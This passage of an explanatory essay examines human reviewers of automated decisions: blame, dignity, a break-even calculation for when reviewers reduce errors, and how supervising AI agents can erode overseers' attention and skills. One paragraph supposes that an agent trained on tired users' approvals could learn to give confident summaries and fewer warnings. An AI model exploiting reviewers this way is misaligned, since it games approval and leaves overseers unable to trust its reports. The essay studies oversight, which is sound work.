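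The investigators were partly to blame, since the mismatch was obvious and Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. How much blame a reviewer deserves should depend on whether they had a fair chance to prevent the error. A loan officer can reasonably be expected to notice a false income figure if they have 15 minutes, the full file and a manager who welcomes disagreement, but not if they have ten seconds and only a score.

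Reviewers can also be blamed for either following a system or overriding it. Spanish police risk blame for lowering a VioGén score, while the Detroit investigators got into trouble for trusting a match. Where following the system is usually safer for the reviewer, fear of blame makes involvement more nominal. If following it were as risky as overriding it, reviewers might check more carefully, but they might also spend more time on paperwork to defend themselves in an inquiry.

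### Dignity and unforeseen cases

A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy might still be worth having. AlgoSoc lists eight roles for a human in the loop, which the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified in 2023. Besides correcting errors, a person may give reasons for a decision, treat its subject with dignity, slow a process down or limit the damage when something goes wrong. Less flattering roles include taking legal responsibility and signalling that some regulatory work has been done.

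The argument from dignity is that people deserve to have someone consider their circumstances before making a serious decision about them. Accuracy statistics can't refute this, because it concerns how an organisation treats people as well as what it decides. Green agrees that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. But a nominal reviewer who never opens the file has not considered the applicant's circumstances, and a letter implying otherwise is misleading. The argument therefore supports a few careful reviews over many superficial ones. Some applicants may also find it more degrading to depend on an official's mood or prejudices than on a score.

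People may also cope better than machines do with situations nobody anticipated. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that human oversight lets people contribute context and expertise and respond to unexpected events. A reviewer could then be a slight burden most of the time but very useful on rare occasions.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the system fails. Take the reviewers from the earlier example, who caught 60 percent of errors and overturned about 3 percent of correct decisions. With a very good system that made 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, they raised the total to 35, adding 25 errors a month. Now suppose that a broken data feed causes 500 errors in one month. The same reviewers would reduce the total to about 216, preventing 284. If all errors are equally serious, they reduce errors overall only if the share of months with such a failure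 is greater than:

**25 / (25 + 284) ≈ 0.08**

That is about one month in twelve. If failures are rarer, the bank would do better to monitor for them and bring in reviewers only when one occurs. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors during a failure as usual. The physicians who kept following a broken diagnostic system give reason to doubt that. The argument is strongest when a reviewer can see that a case is unusual, for example because the applicant explains that they have just been released from hospital.

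### AI agents and the skills of their reviewers

Supervising an AI agent can be harder than checking a score because the agent takes many steps and produces long records of its work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Their position paper draws on existing research from several fields rather than a new experiment.

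The decline can happen within a session, as approval fatigue wears down attention, and over months, as people lose skills they no longer practise. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code gets less practice at finding faults in it, and a beginner may never learn how. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

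Better agents could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions and its user reviews 50 actions a day. The user would encounter a mistake about once every 20 working days, and so get little practice at recognising them. This is the problem Bainbridge described in 1983, applied to office work.

An agent might learn to exploit tired reviewers. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, training on those approvals could produce more confident summaries and fewer useful warnings. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened in any particular agent.

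The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence that supervising agents erodes skills. Much of the evidence on skills comes from other uses of AI. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and the Polish endoscopists who may have lost skill were examining patients, not supervising agents. A better test would measure how well people find errors without help, have some of them supervise agents for six months while the others do the work themselves, and then measure both groups again.

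In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while the work continues. This difference is real, but people could still adapt. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent, which may be a sensible way to use limited attention.

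Their remedies include breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They also suggest that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Another proposal is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. Green cites earlier experiments in which this helped, but it did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds, so an employer should test it before relying on it.

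Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. An employer that chooses software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with confident reviewers who rarely catch the software's errors.

### When people discover that a review was superficial

An applicant may feel reassured that an officer reviewed their loan, then learn that the officer spends four seconds on each file. The fairness experiments described earlier can't show how much confidence the applicant would lose, because none of them led people to expect a careful review and then revealed a superficial one. The closest comparison is Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement version, which participants rated only slightly fairer than the machine alone. That suggests a superficial review adds little confidence when it is described honestly, but those participants had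 not been promised a careful one beforehand.

A misleading letter about the review could do more damage than an honest one, because the applicant might doubt the bank's integrity and stop trusting the bank as well as the review. Green's warning about a "false sense of security" implies that the public would lose some confidence if it knew how little reviewers can do. But Green bases the warning on policies, court rulings and research about reviewers' performance, and did not measure anyone's confidence before and after they learned this.

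Confidence might also survive a low override rate. An applicant who hears that officers change only 1 percent of proposals could conclude that the software is nearly always right. People who got their loan may not care how the bank reached its decision. Confidence probably depends more on why the rate is low than on the rate itself.

An experiment could separate these reactions. Participants would read about a refused loan, and most would learn that an officer had reviewed it. Some of these would then be told that the officer changes 1 percent of proposals and catches nearly all planted errors, and others that the officer changes 1 percent and spends four seconds on each file. A comparison group would never hear about an officer. If those told of the four-second reviews trusted the bank less than the comparison group did, an exposed nominal review would be worse for confidence than having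 no reviewer.
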